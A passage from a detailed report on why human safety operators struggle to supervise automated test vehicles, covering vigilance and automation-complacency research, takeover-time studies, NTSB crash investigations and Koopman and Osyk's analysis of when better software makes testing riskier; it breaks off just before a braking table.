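A lapse in attention itself needs explaining, since it might come from sleepiness, looking away, daydreaming or a deliberate rest. Boredom with human inventions can't fully explain the vigilance decrement, because jumping spiders show it too. In an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, spiders' detections fell from about 57 to 40 percent over three periods of roughly four minutes, while people's fell from about 80 to 70 percent. Caffeine reduced the decline in spiders.

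Klein and Feltmate expect no single theory to fully explain why attention fades, since several causes can operate at once. Recent data fit a mixture of changing expectations and wandering attention better than a simple loss of perceptual ability.

### Rare signals are easier to miss

If expectations affect detection, people should miss more signals when signals are rare, even at the start of a watch. Baddeley and Colquhoun tested this in 1969 by showing people a row of six discs every two seconds and asking them to report when one disc was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2 to 36 percent. When larger discs were rare, people were more cautious about reporting them, making fewer hits and fewer false alarms. They grew more cautious over time, especially when larger discs were rarest, but their sensitivity did not change.

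People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it rarely appears, which researchers call the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools among overlapping pictures of objects. People missed about 7 percent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and about 30 percent when only 1 percent of the displays did. Later work by Wolfe and colleagues traced much of the effect to a change in criterion, meaning that people needed stronger evidence before they reported a target when targets were rare.

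Unlike the vigilance decrement, the low-prevalence effect does not depend on a long watch. A break won't remove it, because the signals are just as rare afterwards. As an automated vehicle's software improves and failures become rarer, the remaining ones may also become harder for testers to catch.

Training can help somewhat. The National Academies chapter cites several experiments in which people who had practised with frequent signals later did better than people who had practised with rare ones, regardless of how often signals then appeared. This is one reason to show operators many failures in training, and perhaps to plant test events during their work.

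### Watching a machine that usually works

In these experiments, the person has to find every signal. When someone supervises automation, the machine handles most problems and the person only has to catch the ones it misses.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that such complacency affects how well people watch. Participants flew a simple simulator on a personal computer. They used a joystick to keep a target centred and switched pumps on and off to keep fuel levels steady, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges.

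Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe the set-up more fully in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, where they used it with 24 adults. Sixteen times every ten minutes, one of four pointers drifted off centre. Normally a red light came on and the system corrected the fault within four seconds. When the system failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

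For some participants, the system's reliability stayed constant at either 14 or 9 of the 16 faults caught in each ten-minute block. For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone did four 30-minute sessions.

Participants whose automation varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80 percent of the faults it missed, while detection in the constant-reliability group stayed low. In the 1993 paper, which covers 40 participants, the difference became substantial after about 20 minutes. In the last 20 minutes of the 1992 version, the researchers switched the automation off, so participants had to catch every fault themselves. The constant-reliability group improved but still didn't catch up with the others.

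The system's consistency seems to have mattered more than how often it failed. Participants whose system missed seven faults every ten minutes did no better than those whose system missed two. This is surprising because the first group saw frequent failures, and it means that the rarity of failures can't explain the result. The researchers suggest that people form an early opinion of a machine that always behaves the same way and stop revising it, but keep reassessing a machine whose behavior varies.

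The effect appeared only when participants had other work to do. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability was constant. This supports giving a safety operator no duties except watching and taking over. But an operator with only that duty may still become less attentive over hours of watching, as participants did in Mackworth's clock test. Failures in the simulator were also fairly frequent, and even its more reliable system was wrong far more often than people would tolerate in a car on a public road.

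### Can it be rational to look away?

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word "complacency". Someone with several things to watch can't look at them all at once, so it makes sense to look least often at the one that rarely goes wrong. A person who does this will sometimes miss a failure through bad luck, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and then show that they looked less often.

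In the simulator, a fault lasted ten seconds, so a participant who checked the gauges every 20 seconds would catch only about half of the faults, even with perfect eyesight. Catching them all would take a glance at least every ten seconds, or 60 glances in ten minutes. With the more reliable system, those 60 glances would catch only two faults. The researchers had also told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, and some may simply have followed that instruction.

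But this explains only part of the result. If participants had adjusted their glances sensibly to the failure rate, those with seven failures to catch should have looked more often than those with two and detected a larger share, but they didn't. Participants whose automation varied in reliability faced an average of four or five failures and did much better than either group.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, accepted that researchers need to measure people's checking directly. They cited experiments that did so, including work by Bahner and colleagues on an automated aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated plant. The experimenters knew which readings a person had to look at to verify each diagnosis and recorded which ones people opened. People often accepted the diagnosis without making all the necessary checks. Parasuraman and Manzey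 found complacency in both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure it.

Moray and Inagaki's objection is strongest when a person has several worthwhile tasks and can miss something without serious harm. It is a useful warning against blaming operators purely because they missed a failure. It is a weaker excuse for a safety operator in city traffic, because missing one failure could kill somebody, nothing else in the job is as important as the road, and the operator may have a couple of seconds to respond. The sensible rate of checking is therefore close to continuous, however well the car has been driving.

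### When attention holds up

Breaks are among the best-supported ways to maintain attention, and they can be short. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, people watched for double steps on a clock-like dial while also responding to occasional flashes of light. Without interruptions, they detected fewer steps and responded more slowly as time went on. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. Breaks are harder to arrange in a moving car because the operator has to park or hand over to somebody else first.

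Feedback also helps. In a short history of vigilance research, Noyes lists it with shorter working periods and breaks among the things that improved performance in Mackworth's experiments. Feedback is easy to provide in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows about every signal. On a real watch, a missed signal may go unnoticed unless it causes trouble or someone checks the recordings.

Obvious signals are easier to detect, and detection of them declines less during a long watch. Experiments have found that detection improves as signals last longer, up to about four seconds, and that combining sound and vision works better than either alone. Making sounds louder halfway through a session increased detections for the rest of it. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when signals stay in place until someone notices them.

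That is encouraging for faults that leave a warning on a screen. Road hazards also last longer than a jump of Mackworth's pointer, but noticing one helps only if there is still time to respond. At Tempe, an operator who first noticed the pedestrian in the last second before the crash could have done very little.

The evidence on varied work is less consistent. Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline in performance, although participants missed many signals throughout. Jerison had people watch three displays and found that their performance declined from the first signal. Loeb and colleagues found that slightly increasing mental demand improved performance, but increasing it further made performance worse. Adding tasks to keep an operator awake is therefore risky, especially since competing tasks produced the complacency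 in Parasuraman's simulator.

Switching between watching and doing looks more promising. In another experiment in the 1992 report, participants handed one task to the automation for ten minutes and were no worse at it after taking it back than before. We can infer little from this about someone who has been watching for hours, but it fits Bainbridge's suggestion of regular hands-on work.

Practice can make detection almost automatic. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they could recognise the signals with little effort, and the trained people then performed steadily through the session. Practice works best when the operator knows exactly what a failure looks like, such as a car repeatedly braking late for cyclists. It is less likely to help with a failure that nobody has seen before.

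Attention declines faster in people who are tired or have been drinking. Stimulants slow the decline. Rest is necessary but not sufficient, because even well-rested participants get worse over an ordinary session.

### From the laboratory to the road

Laboratory tasks differ from real monitoring in ways that could make attention either harder or easier to sustain. Most give participants less to look at than the view through a windscreen, and nothing happens to a participant who misses a signal. But the signals are far more frequent. Thirty an hour is common in vigilance experiments, while an operator supervising mature software might go for days without a failure that matters. The experiments therefore probably overstate how dull real monitoring is, and also how often operators are reminded of its purpose.

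Higher stakes don't reliably keep detections from falling, as the wartime radar operators showed. In 1977, John Swets reviewed about 30 newer studies, roughly half of them from industry rather than the laboratory. They still usually found that people became more cautious about reporting a signal over time, and this often accounted for the entire fall in detections.

Methods that measure attention well can make the task less realistic. Klein and Feltmate point out that researchers have encouraged false alarms, or asked for a confidence rating after each response, so that they could calculate sensitivity properly. Pressing a button every two seconds is a different job from monitoring equipment that may need no input all morning. Klein and Feltmate recommend using several kinds of study, since no single design gives both good control and a realistic task.

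Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish the vigilance needed on a long, straight road with little traffic from the more active sustained attention needed in a city at rush hour. A test vehicle may encounter both conditions in one shift. The clock experiments apply better to the empty road than to heavy traffic. In heavy traffic, the operator has plenty to look at but may watch the other vehicles closely without checking what the automated one is about to do.

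## How people supervise automated vehicles

Driving studies are closer to the safety operator's job than tests in which people watch a pointer on a blank dial. Researchers put someone in a real or simulated self-driving car, record where they look, and then arrange for something to go wrong. Most studies use simulators, where participants know they can't get hurt. A few use real cars on test tracks, with soft obstacles.

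The results depend heavily on whether the car gives a warning. In a *requested takeover*, the system detects that it can't continue and sounds an alarm or displays a message. In a *silent failure*, the car gives no warning and the person has to notice the problem alone. Safety operators must be ready for both, but silent failures are usually more dangerous, because a car that hasn't detected a pedestrian can't warn anyone about them.

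### Where people look

People often look at the road less when the car is driving, though how much less depends on what else they have to do. In a study by Pipkorn and colleagues, participants had other tasks to do, and they directed 75 percent of their gaze at the road when driving by hand and 41 percent when the car drove (cited in Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*).

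Cai and colleagues studied where people look when they have no other task. They put 34 people in a simulator built around a real Peugeot. Its Level 3 system drove through towns, roadworks and a motorway traffic jam, and sometimes asked them to take over. A tablet displayed the speed limit, upcoming events and how well the car perceived its surroundings. When the car drove, participants spent about 1.6 times as much of their time looking at the tablet as they did when driving manually, and about a third as much looking at the speedometer. The time they spent looking through the windscreen did not differ significantly.

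This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers counted the scenery on both sides of the road as part of the windscreen view, so looking at a field counted the same as watching the car ahead. More worryingly, while taking control, participants looked outside about a third less than during automated driving, and at the tablet more than five times as much. A display that explains the takeover can draw people's eyes away from the road just when they need to look at it.

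Average glance lengths don't show the longest glances away from the road, and a hazard can appear and become unavoidable during a single glance. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports some very long glances recorded on a Swedish test track. The researchers put 106 Volvo employees in a car that steered itself and followed another car at about 70 km/h. In the first of three experiments, they told 30 people that the car could drive the whole route but that they should still supervise it.

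Within half an hour, all 30 participants had looked away from the road for more than two seconds at a time, and 11 had looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight. In the longest glance, a participant looked at the centre of the steering wheel for 39.6 seconds. A car at 70 km/h travels about 770 metres in that time.

Drowsiness developed just as quickly. Three of the 30 participants rated themselves extremely sleepy, and one was asleep when an obstacle appeared at the end of the drive. The car braked by itself. When asked afterwards to press the brake, this participant pressed the accelerator.

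In the other two experiments, the car showed a warning when people looked away for too long, and the researchers gave much fuller instructions. In the second, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. Only two of the 76 people in these experiments became extremely sleepy, and none fell asleep, though the numbers are too small to show a reliable effect on sleepiness. Since the warnings and the instructions changed together, the experiments can't show how much each contributed.

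### When the car asks for help

*Takeover time* is the time from the alarm, or the start of a critical event, to the person's first steering, braking or button press. In that time the person has to notice the alarm, work out what is happening, choose a response and move their hands and feet to the controls. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest synthesis of these measurements, combines 129 studies, nearly all in simulators, with 4,556 people in total. The 520 average takeover times reported for different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

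The most informative results compare two conditions within the same experiment.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.3 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else | 1.2 seconds longer |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.5 seconds longer |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | 0.3 seconds longer |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.5 seconds shorter |
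| Getting a request, compared with none | 0.6 seconds shorter |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.0 second shorter |
| Alarm with sound or vibration, compared with a visual one alone | 1.4 seconds shorter |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of alarm each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no clear effect, although some experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

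Holding a device probably slows people so much partly because they have to put it down. In other work that Zhang and colleagues describe, moving the arms from another task to the controls took longer than perceiving the alarm and deciding what to do. An operator whose hands are already near the wheel can save much of this time. Looking at a mounted screen delayed people far less on average than holding a phone, but this applies only when an alarm alerts them. Someone reading a screen during a failure that triggers no alarm may not look up at all.

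### Why the average is a poor basis for design

Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding from their results that people need about three seconds to take over, and several reasons support their warning.

People take longer to respond when they are given more time. In one experiment they braked 0.87 seconds after a red stop sign appeared, while in another they took 19.8 seconds to respond to a 60-second countdown. The second group had time to check the mirrors and adjust their seats, and no reason to hurry. An average across such experiments therefore depends partly on how much time the researchers allowed.

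Crashes also depend on the slowest responses. Takeover times bunch together at the short end and have a long tail of slow ones, so the mean is higher than the median, the time by which half of people have responded. In 14 studies that reported both, it was about 12 percent higher. A rough calculation shows what this could mean for a designer who allows exactly 2.72 seconds. Suppose that individual times follow a log-normal curve, which is a common shape for data like these. For this curve,

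mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2)

where σ measures how widely the times are spread on a logarithmic scale. A ratio of 1.123 gives a σ of about 0.48. With that spread, about 40 percent of drivers would still not have acted after 2.72 seconds. One in 20 would need more than 5.3 seconds, and one in 100 more than 7.4. At 100 km/h, the average driver would cover about 76 metres before responding and the slowest one in 100 more than 200 metres. The true figures will vary with the situation, but allowing the average time always leaves out a large share of drivers.

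Even this calculation is probably optimistic. Some participants never responded, and the published averages leave them out. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many had already practised.

Several of the studies found that people who had little time, or whose minds were busy, responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Takeover time doesn't capture this because it ends when the person first touches the controls. A driver who responds after one second has a short takeover time even if they swerve into the next lane.

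### When no alarm sounds

In experiments that tested conditions both with and without a takeover request, the request shortened takeover times by about 0.6 seconds. Across all studies, average takeover times were slightly shorter without a request, at 2.40 seconds against 2.75, but only 34 of the 520 averages came from such conditions. This comparison is also less fair because the studies without requests mostly used Level 2 systems, whose drivers were supposed to be watching the road already.

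Driving systems in cars already on sale sometimes fail without warning the driver. Condon (2026) reports in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was investigating crashes in which Tesla's system failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility. The investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles.

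People notice a silent failure more quickly when it is more obvious. Supervisors in Merat and Jamson's simulator study took about 2.4 seconds to respond to a vehicle pulling in, but a car that slowly drifts out of its lane is harder to notice. Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) found that drivers with their hands on the wheel took an average of 3.7 seconds to start steering after such a failure, while those with their hands off took 8.5 seconds. All the hands-on drivers acted before the car crossed the lane boundary.

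Supervising an automated car can delay drivers' responses even when they see the hazard in good time. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested 48 drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Each did four nine-minute drives through a town at 30 mph, two manually and two with their hands off the wheel while the car steered and controlled its speed. About once a minute, a pedestrian approached the road or an oncoming car signalled that it was about to turn across the driver's path. Half of these pedestrians and cars stopped short, and the other half would have caused a crash if the driver had done nothing.

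Participants first looked at the hazards that would have caused a crash about equally early whether they were driving by hand or supervising the car, but they acted later when supervising. When a pedestrian crossed from the left, they typically braked or steered 0.6 seconds before the event began when driving and 0.4 seconds after it began when supervising, a delay of about a second. The delay was similar for the turning car and 0.6 seconds for a pedestrian crossing from the right. Supervisors were also less likely to brake or steer for pedestrians who stopped at the kerb, so they had given up some of the early caution of ordinary driving.

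Lee and colleagues had told participants that the system couldn't detect hazards at all, so misplaced trust probably doesn't explain much of the delay. Participants' hands and feet had further to travel. They had also been told to keep the automation on as much as possible, which may have made them reluctant to interrupt it. This matters for test programmes, because an operator whose employer wants long uninterrupted runs is in much the same position.

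The hazards came too often and the drives were too short to test what happens over a long watch. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Greenlee and colleagues asked people to press a button when they detected a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Overall, supervisors did about as well as manual drivers, but they deteriorated more as the drive went on, raising more false alarms and getting worse at telling hazards from harmless events. In laboratory studies, by contrast, people usually grow more cautious about reporting anything, so the findings about caution and lapses may not fully apply to driving.

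People may also misjudge how ready they are. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study which found that people using automation recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand, yet overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond. If operators also overestimate their readiness, asking them whether they feel alert is a poor way to check it.

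### Seeing the obstacle and not stepping in

The later experiments by Victor and colleagues are the clearest evidence that drivers can watch the road without being ready to intervene. After half an hour of almost faultless automated driving, the car in front swerved to reveal either an inflatable car or a filled garbage bag about three seconds ahead. Participants could also have seen the obstacle earlier, on a bend, when it was about 14 seconds ahead, before the other car hid it again. This time, their own car would neither brake nor warn them.

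In the second experiment, 16 people read a two-page manual stating that they were responsible for safety and had to supervise continuously. Five of them hit the bag. All five had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds, and none had their hands on the wheel.

The third experiment gave people more preparation. Most of the 60 participants attended a 30-minute class, and the others got the same training individually. The training included videos and an explicit warning that the car would not detect objects on the road. Half of the participants also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen people still crashed, nine who got the reminders and seven who didn't. Across both experiments, 21 of 76 people (28 percent) crashed.

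Many of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had trusted the car or had realised too late that it wasn't going to act. They rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average on a seven-point scale, while the other drivers rated theirs at 3.8. Some of these answers may be rationalisation, but they fit what people did. The drivers had learned in class that the car could not handle obstacles, but after thirty minutes of smooth driving, some believed it could handle everything.

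An earlier failure evidently didn't prepare everyone for a different one, either. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the garbage bag appeared, and six of the 16 participants let it.

The paper's subtitle, which refers to "eyes on threat", slightly overstates how consistently the people who crashed were looking. Looking didn't always prevent a crash, but it still helped. In the third experiment, 38 percent of the people who crashed glanced away at least once during the last five seconds, compared with 7 percent of those who didn't crash.

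The crash rate is weak evidence of how often drivers would crash on public roads. Participants knew they were in an experiment, two test leaders rode with them, and the inflatable car didn't look real. Two of the five people who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene, which would be a strange decision on a real road. The experiments also had no comparison group driving by hand. Still, they show a kind of failure that a camera pointed at the driver's eyes would miss.

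Holding the wheel helped drivers in the study by Hussain and colleagues but not in this one, probably because the failures were different. A driver holding the wheel can feel a steering problem and correct it with a small movement. But a driver who has seen the obstacle and is waiting for the car to avoid it does not steer, even with their hands already on the wheel.

### After weeks of use

Most experiments last less than an hour, but owners and safety operators use the same system for months. If their trust grows with every uneventful trip, their attention might keep falling.

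The AAA Foundation (2023), a US road safety research body, tested drivers before and after they had used a Level 2 car for six to eight weeks. It measured their effort by how readily they responded to a small signal while driving. At first, supervising the car seemed to take more effort than driving by hand, perhaps because people were watching an unfamiliar system closely. After the weeks of use, supervising took less effort than it had at first, at least on undemanding roads.

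Practised drivers need less effort to supervise well, so lower effort doesn't necessarily mean worse supervision. But the decline in effort came on quiet roads, where lapses are most likely. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, which is based on interviews with Tesla users, describes such lapses. One driver recalls forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and switched the system off. Another was "just not paying attention" when first using the car, so inattention doesn't always take months to develop.

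Road conditions can also have the opposite effect. The US motoring organisation AAA (2025) drove several cars with such systems in heavy traffic, for an average of 342 miles each. Something notable went wrong every 9.1 minutes on average, and the driver had to intervene in 85 percent of these cases, or about once every 11 minutes. The most common problem was a poor response to other vehicles cutting in. A driver who has to intervene that often is unlikely to believe the car can manage alone. On an empty motorway, where the system does much better, the same driver may decide that it can, and still believe it when they return to heavy traffic.

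### Crashes with driver assistance

The NTSB has investigated crashes involving Level 2 systems since 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Its page *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists three problems common to these cases: the systems have considerable limits in detecting hazards, drivers can disengage from the task for long periods, and checking whether drivers are touching the steering wheel does not adequately keep them engaged.

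After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked manufacturers to stop their systems from working in conditions they weren't designed for and to monitor drivers' engagement effectively. After a Tesla hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, in 2018, the NTSB asked federal agencies to require driver monitoring and set a performance standard for it.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* describes the latest completed investigations, which concern two crashes in early 2024. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. Skores (2026) reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that one of the cars hit a Honda standing in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver.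 A navigation system probably distracted the Ford's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit stationary vehicles on a motorway in Philadelphia and killed two people. Neither the driver nor the system braked or steered away in either crash.

The NTSB found that the Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distracted, probably by a phone. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on the system and misuse of it. The car was travelling about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, and the NTSB also faulted Ford for letting BlueCruise go that fast. According to Skores, the driver monitoring in both cars missed glances away from the road. Ford replied that investigators had found no defects or equipment failures. That is true, but it is a weak defence because the system was working as designed, and the design relied on a driver who wasn't watching the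 road.

Automation does not cause every crash in which the driver says it was on. In June 2026 a Tesla left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but Condon reports that, according to the NTSB, he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

Crash investigations are good at reconstructing how supervision failed, but they can't show how often it fails because they leave out the many drivers who looked up in time. The driver in the Philadelphia crash was not sober, and nobody can say how a sober driver would have responded.

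### From ordinary drivers to safety operators

Nearly all these results come from members of the public or company staff using a system for a short time. Victor and colleagues excluded people who worked as test drivers. Safety operators are trained and paid, and have a clear duty to watch, so they may not behave like car owners.

Some of the differences should make operators faster at taking over. They expect failures, practise takeovers and usually have their hands and feet near the controls. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined, practice shortened takeover times by about a second on average and anticipation by about half a second. An operator who has seen a prototype brake late dozens of times is also less likely than a Volvo employee on a first drive to think that the car can handle everything.

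Other differences put operators at a disadvantage. They watch for hours rather than 30 minutes, and they drive the same routes for months with software that keeps improving. They also have more reason to hesitate, because their car usually responds to hazards. The participants in the Leeds simulator knew that their car never would, and they still acted as much as a second later than when driving by hand.

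The phone use among Uber's trained operators suggests that employing people to supervise doesn't by itself keep them attentive, and the NTSB lists complacency among safety drivers as one of the main safety issues in testing. The Tempe operator responded to an alert earlier in the drive in three seconds, close to the average in the simulators. This is only one response, but it shows that someone can respond normally to an alarm and still miss a failure that triggers no alarm minutes later.

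These records can't show how quickly an attentive operator typically reacts, or how many operators are attentive at a given moment. Zhang and colleagues think simulator studies are better at showing what makes people slower than at predicting exact reaction times on the road, and the same caution seems right when applying the studies to professional operators. Long uneventful drives, phones, silent failures and trust in the car are likely to slow professionals' reactions too. To find out by how much, a test programme will have to measure its operators in its own vehicles, with particular attention to the slowest responses.

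## Deciding whether a test vehicle can be supervised safely

A safety operator's quick reactions help only if the vehicle's failures leave time to react. A test programme therefore has to assess whether anyone could supervise the vehicle, as well as how its operators perform. A system's *supervisability* is the extent to which a human supervisor can catch its failures, given their kind, frequency and speed. A prototype that often brakes a little late for parked cars may be easy to supervise, while one that swerves towards oncoming traffic once a month may be impossible to supervise.

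### Three claims to support

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, set out how a developer could argue that human supervision makes its road testing safe. They wanted developers to write a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. A credible one should support three claims:

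- The supervisor is alert and can respond to a failure in time.
- The supervisor handles the failure adequately.
- The system's failures are compatible with effective human supervision.

Training, rest and attention checks can support the claims about the operator, but they don't change how quickly the vehicle can swerve. To support the claim about the vehicle, a company needs evidence of how its own system fails.

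An operator also needs working equipment to handle a failure, since braking in time achieves little if the system keeps accelerating. Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021), a guide for people who review British trials, explains that many trials rely on a safety driver so that the organisers don't have to prove the automated system safe. The organisers still have to prove that the driver's overrides work, by analysing how each part could fail and by physically testing the overrides.

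Koopman's *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* distinguishes limitations from misbehaviours. A limitation is a predictable boundary that the supervisor understands and can comfortably manage, such as a car that never responds to traffic lights. Misbehaviours include sudden swerves and bursts of acceleration, and Koopman regards those that an ordinary supervisor can't reasonably correct as design defects. He thinks a car that stops at most traffic lights is arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none, because people quickly learn to stop for every light themselves if the car never does. Warning the operator that the car "might not detect all traffic lights" doesn't help much, because the operator still doesn't know which ones to watch.

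### How often the system fails

Koopman and Osyk divide systems into five regions according to how often they fail.

| How often the system fails | What to expect from the supervisor |
|---|---|
| Every few seconds, dangerously | Should end the test; the vehicle doesn't belong on a public road |
| Moderately often, but works or fails harmlessly most of the time | Likely to stay attentive, because the next failure may be minutes away; skill and eventual fatigue set the limits |
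| Infrequently | May lose focus, then respond too late or wrongly |
| Very infrequently, with warnings for most failures | Can be fairly disengaged and still cope, if the warning comes early enough |
| Almost never | Is there in case the developer is wrong about "never"; very hard to assess |

Supervisors probably become less reliable with each row down the table, but they also have fewer failures to catch. The danger therefore peaks in the middle, where the system still fails often enough to hurt people but too rarely to keep supervisors alert. In Koopman's hypothetical example, the supervisor of a car that stops at only half of all stop signs stays ready to brake at each one. If the car has stopped at 999 in a row, hardly any supervisor will be ready when it drives through the next.

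Koopman and Osyk advise stricter checks on operators' attention and continual training as a system becomes moderately reliable, although a company might expect to relax supervision as its software improves. Uber relaxed supervision in 2017 when it switched to lone operators, but it justified the switch by simpler note-taking rather than better software.

### Why a better system can be more dangerous to test

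The danger from failures that the supervisor doesn't deal with is a simple product:

unmitigated failures per mile = system failures per mile × chance that the supervisor misses or mishandles a failure

An unmitigated failure doesn't always cause a crash, since the road may be empty. But the calculation is useful only if "failure" means that the vehicle would have done something dangerous without the operator's intervention. Counting every clumsy lane change as a failure would make the operators look far more successful than they are.

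Suppose a company tests three versions of its software. These figures are invented.

| Version | Miles per system failure | Failures the operator misses or mishandles | Miles per unmitigated failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| Middle | 1,000 | 5% | 20,000 |
| Late | 100,000 | 30% | about 333,000 |

The middle version fails a tenth as often as the early one, but it is five times as dangerous to test because the operator is 50 times as likely to miss a failure. Testing becomes more dangerous whenever the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. If the miss rate had risen only to 1 percent, the two versions would have been equally dangerous to test.

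The late version is safer mainly because it rarely fails. Even with nobody watching, it would have one unmitigated failure per 100,000 miles, the same rate as the early version with an almost perfect operator.

Operators can also create danger when the system is working properly. Someone who brakes hard for a hazard that the car was already handling may be hit from behind. Koopman and Osyk describe their product as only part of the total, and harmful interventions can be added as a separate term:

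dangerous events per mile = (system failures per mile × miss rate) + harmful interventions per mile

Suppose operators cause one such event every 500,000 miles, another invented figure. The middle version's rate hardly changes, from one dangerous event per 20,000 miles to one per 19,000. The late version's rate rises from one per 333,000 to one per 200,000, with the operator causing 40 percent of the danger. The late version is still half as dangerous as it would be with no operator. Telling operators to intervene at the slightest doubt would reduce misses but probably cause more harmful interventions, so a company has to count both.

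### Is the dangerous middle real?

Koopman and Osyk drew their curves from hypothetical data, so the peak in the middle is a prediction. Laboratory research supports part of that prediction. The NTSB cites work by Davies and Parasuraman (1982) showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, which fits the low-prevalence effect in visual search.

But a higher miss rate does not necessarily make testing more dangerous. In the search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the share of tools missed roughly quadrupled when tools became 50 times rarer, so the number missed per 100 displays fell from about 3.5 to 0.3. If operators behaved like this, the better system would be much safer to test. Parasuraman's flight simulator study supports the same conclusion, because participants whose automation failed less often were no worse at catching its failures.

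The miss rate could rise by a larger factor on the road because a good operator starts from a much lower rate. A miss rate of 7 percent can grow only 14-fold before the person misses everything, but one of 0.1 percent can grow a thousandfold. A change in habits might cause a rise that large, though a slight dulling of attention wouldn't. The Tempe operator looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. An operator who used to watch constantly but starts looking down that often may go from missing almost nothing to missing a large share of sudden failures.

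*Safety Drivers for Robocars* notes that people using ordinary cruise control stay alert because they have to adjust it every few miles, and they rarely fail to brake when traffic slows ahead. It adds that some drivers ignored the road once Tesla's Autopilot also kept the car in its lane, though Tesla claimed that there were few of them and that car and driver together still performed well overall. Even if the company's claim about average performance is correct, it is weak evidence that a prototype can be supervised safely in city traffic, where a few inattentive minutes can matter more than many easy motorway miles.

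Supervisors will probably miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer, but nobody has shown that every test programme goes through a period when better software makes testing more dangerous. A developer needs to estimate both the failure rate and the miss rate to find out whether its own programme has done so.

### How much time the operator has

For a hazard ahead, a developer can calculate how long the operator can wait before braking:

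t = (d − v²/2a) / v

Here t is the time available before braking must start, d is the distance to the hazard when the operator could first notice it, v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration under full braking. The car needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Subtracting this from d leaves the distance the car can cover before the brakes must come on, and dividing by v gives t.

For the Tempe car as it reached the straight, d was 243 feet (74 metres), v was 44 mph (19.7 metres per second) and a was 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared. The car needed 21 metres to stop. That left 53 metres, which it would cover in about 2.7 seconds at that speed. At 45 mph the result is 2.6 seconds.

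The NTSB's more cautious figure of 1.9 seconds is, allowing for rounding, the 3.9 seconds left before impact minus the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop. But a braking car slows down, so it would take longer to reach the pedestrian than a car that kept its speed. The formula allows for this by subtracting only half of the stopping time. The NTSB's method slightly understates how long braking could physically have been delayed, but it leaves a margin for brakes that take a moment to reach full force, which is sensible when planning tests.

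The distance d is usually the hardest figure to get right, because an operator who isn't expecting a hazard will notice it later than someone looking for it. According to Green, the Tempe police started from 637 feet, the distance at which their officer saw the stand-in pedestrian. They took off a third to represent a wider range of drivers, halved the result to allow for surprise, and took off another third so that 85 percent of drivers would see the pedestrian. This left 143 feet (44 metres).

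Green says the police treated the 143 feet as 2.2 seconds to respond, enough for drivers who need 0.6 to 1.25 seconds. But the car needed almost half of that distance to stop, so the formula gives only 1.1 seconds, and some attentive drivers would have responded too late to avoid her. Green doubts the reductions themselves, which the police took from a footnote that didn't explain their source. The formula therefore gives either 1.1 or 2.7 seconds for the same car on the same road, depending on when an unprepared person would have noticed her.

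Speed and late-appearing hazards quickly use up the margin. This table assumes the same 0.92 g braking as at Tempe.

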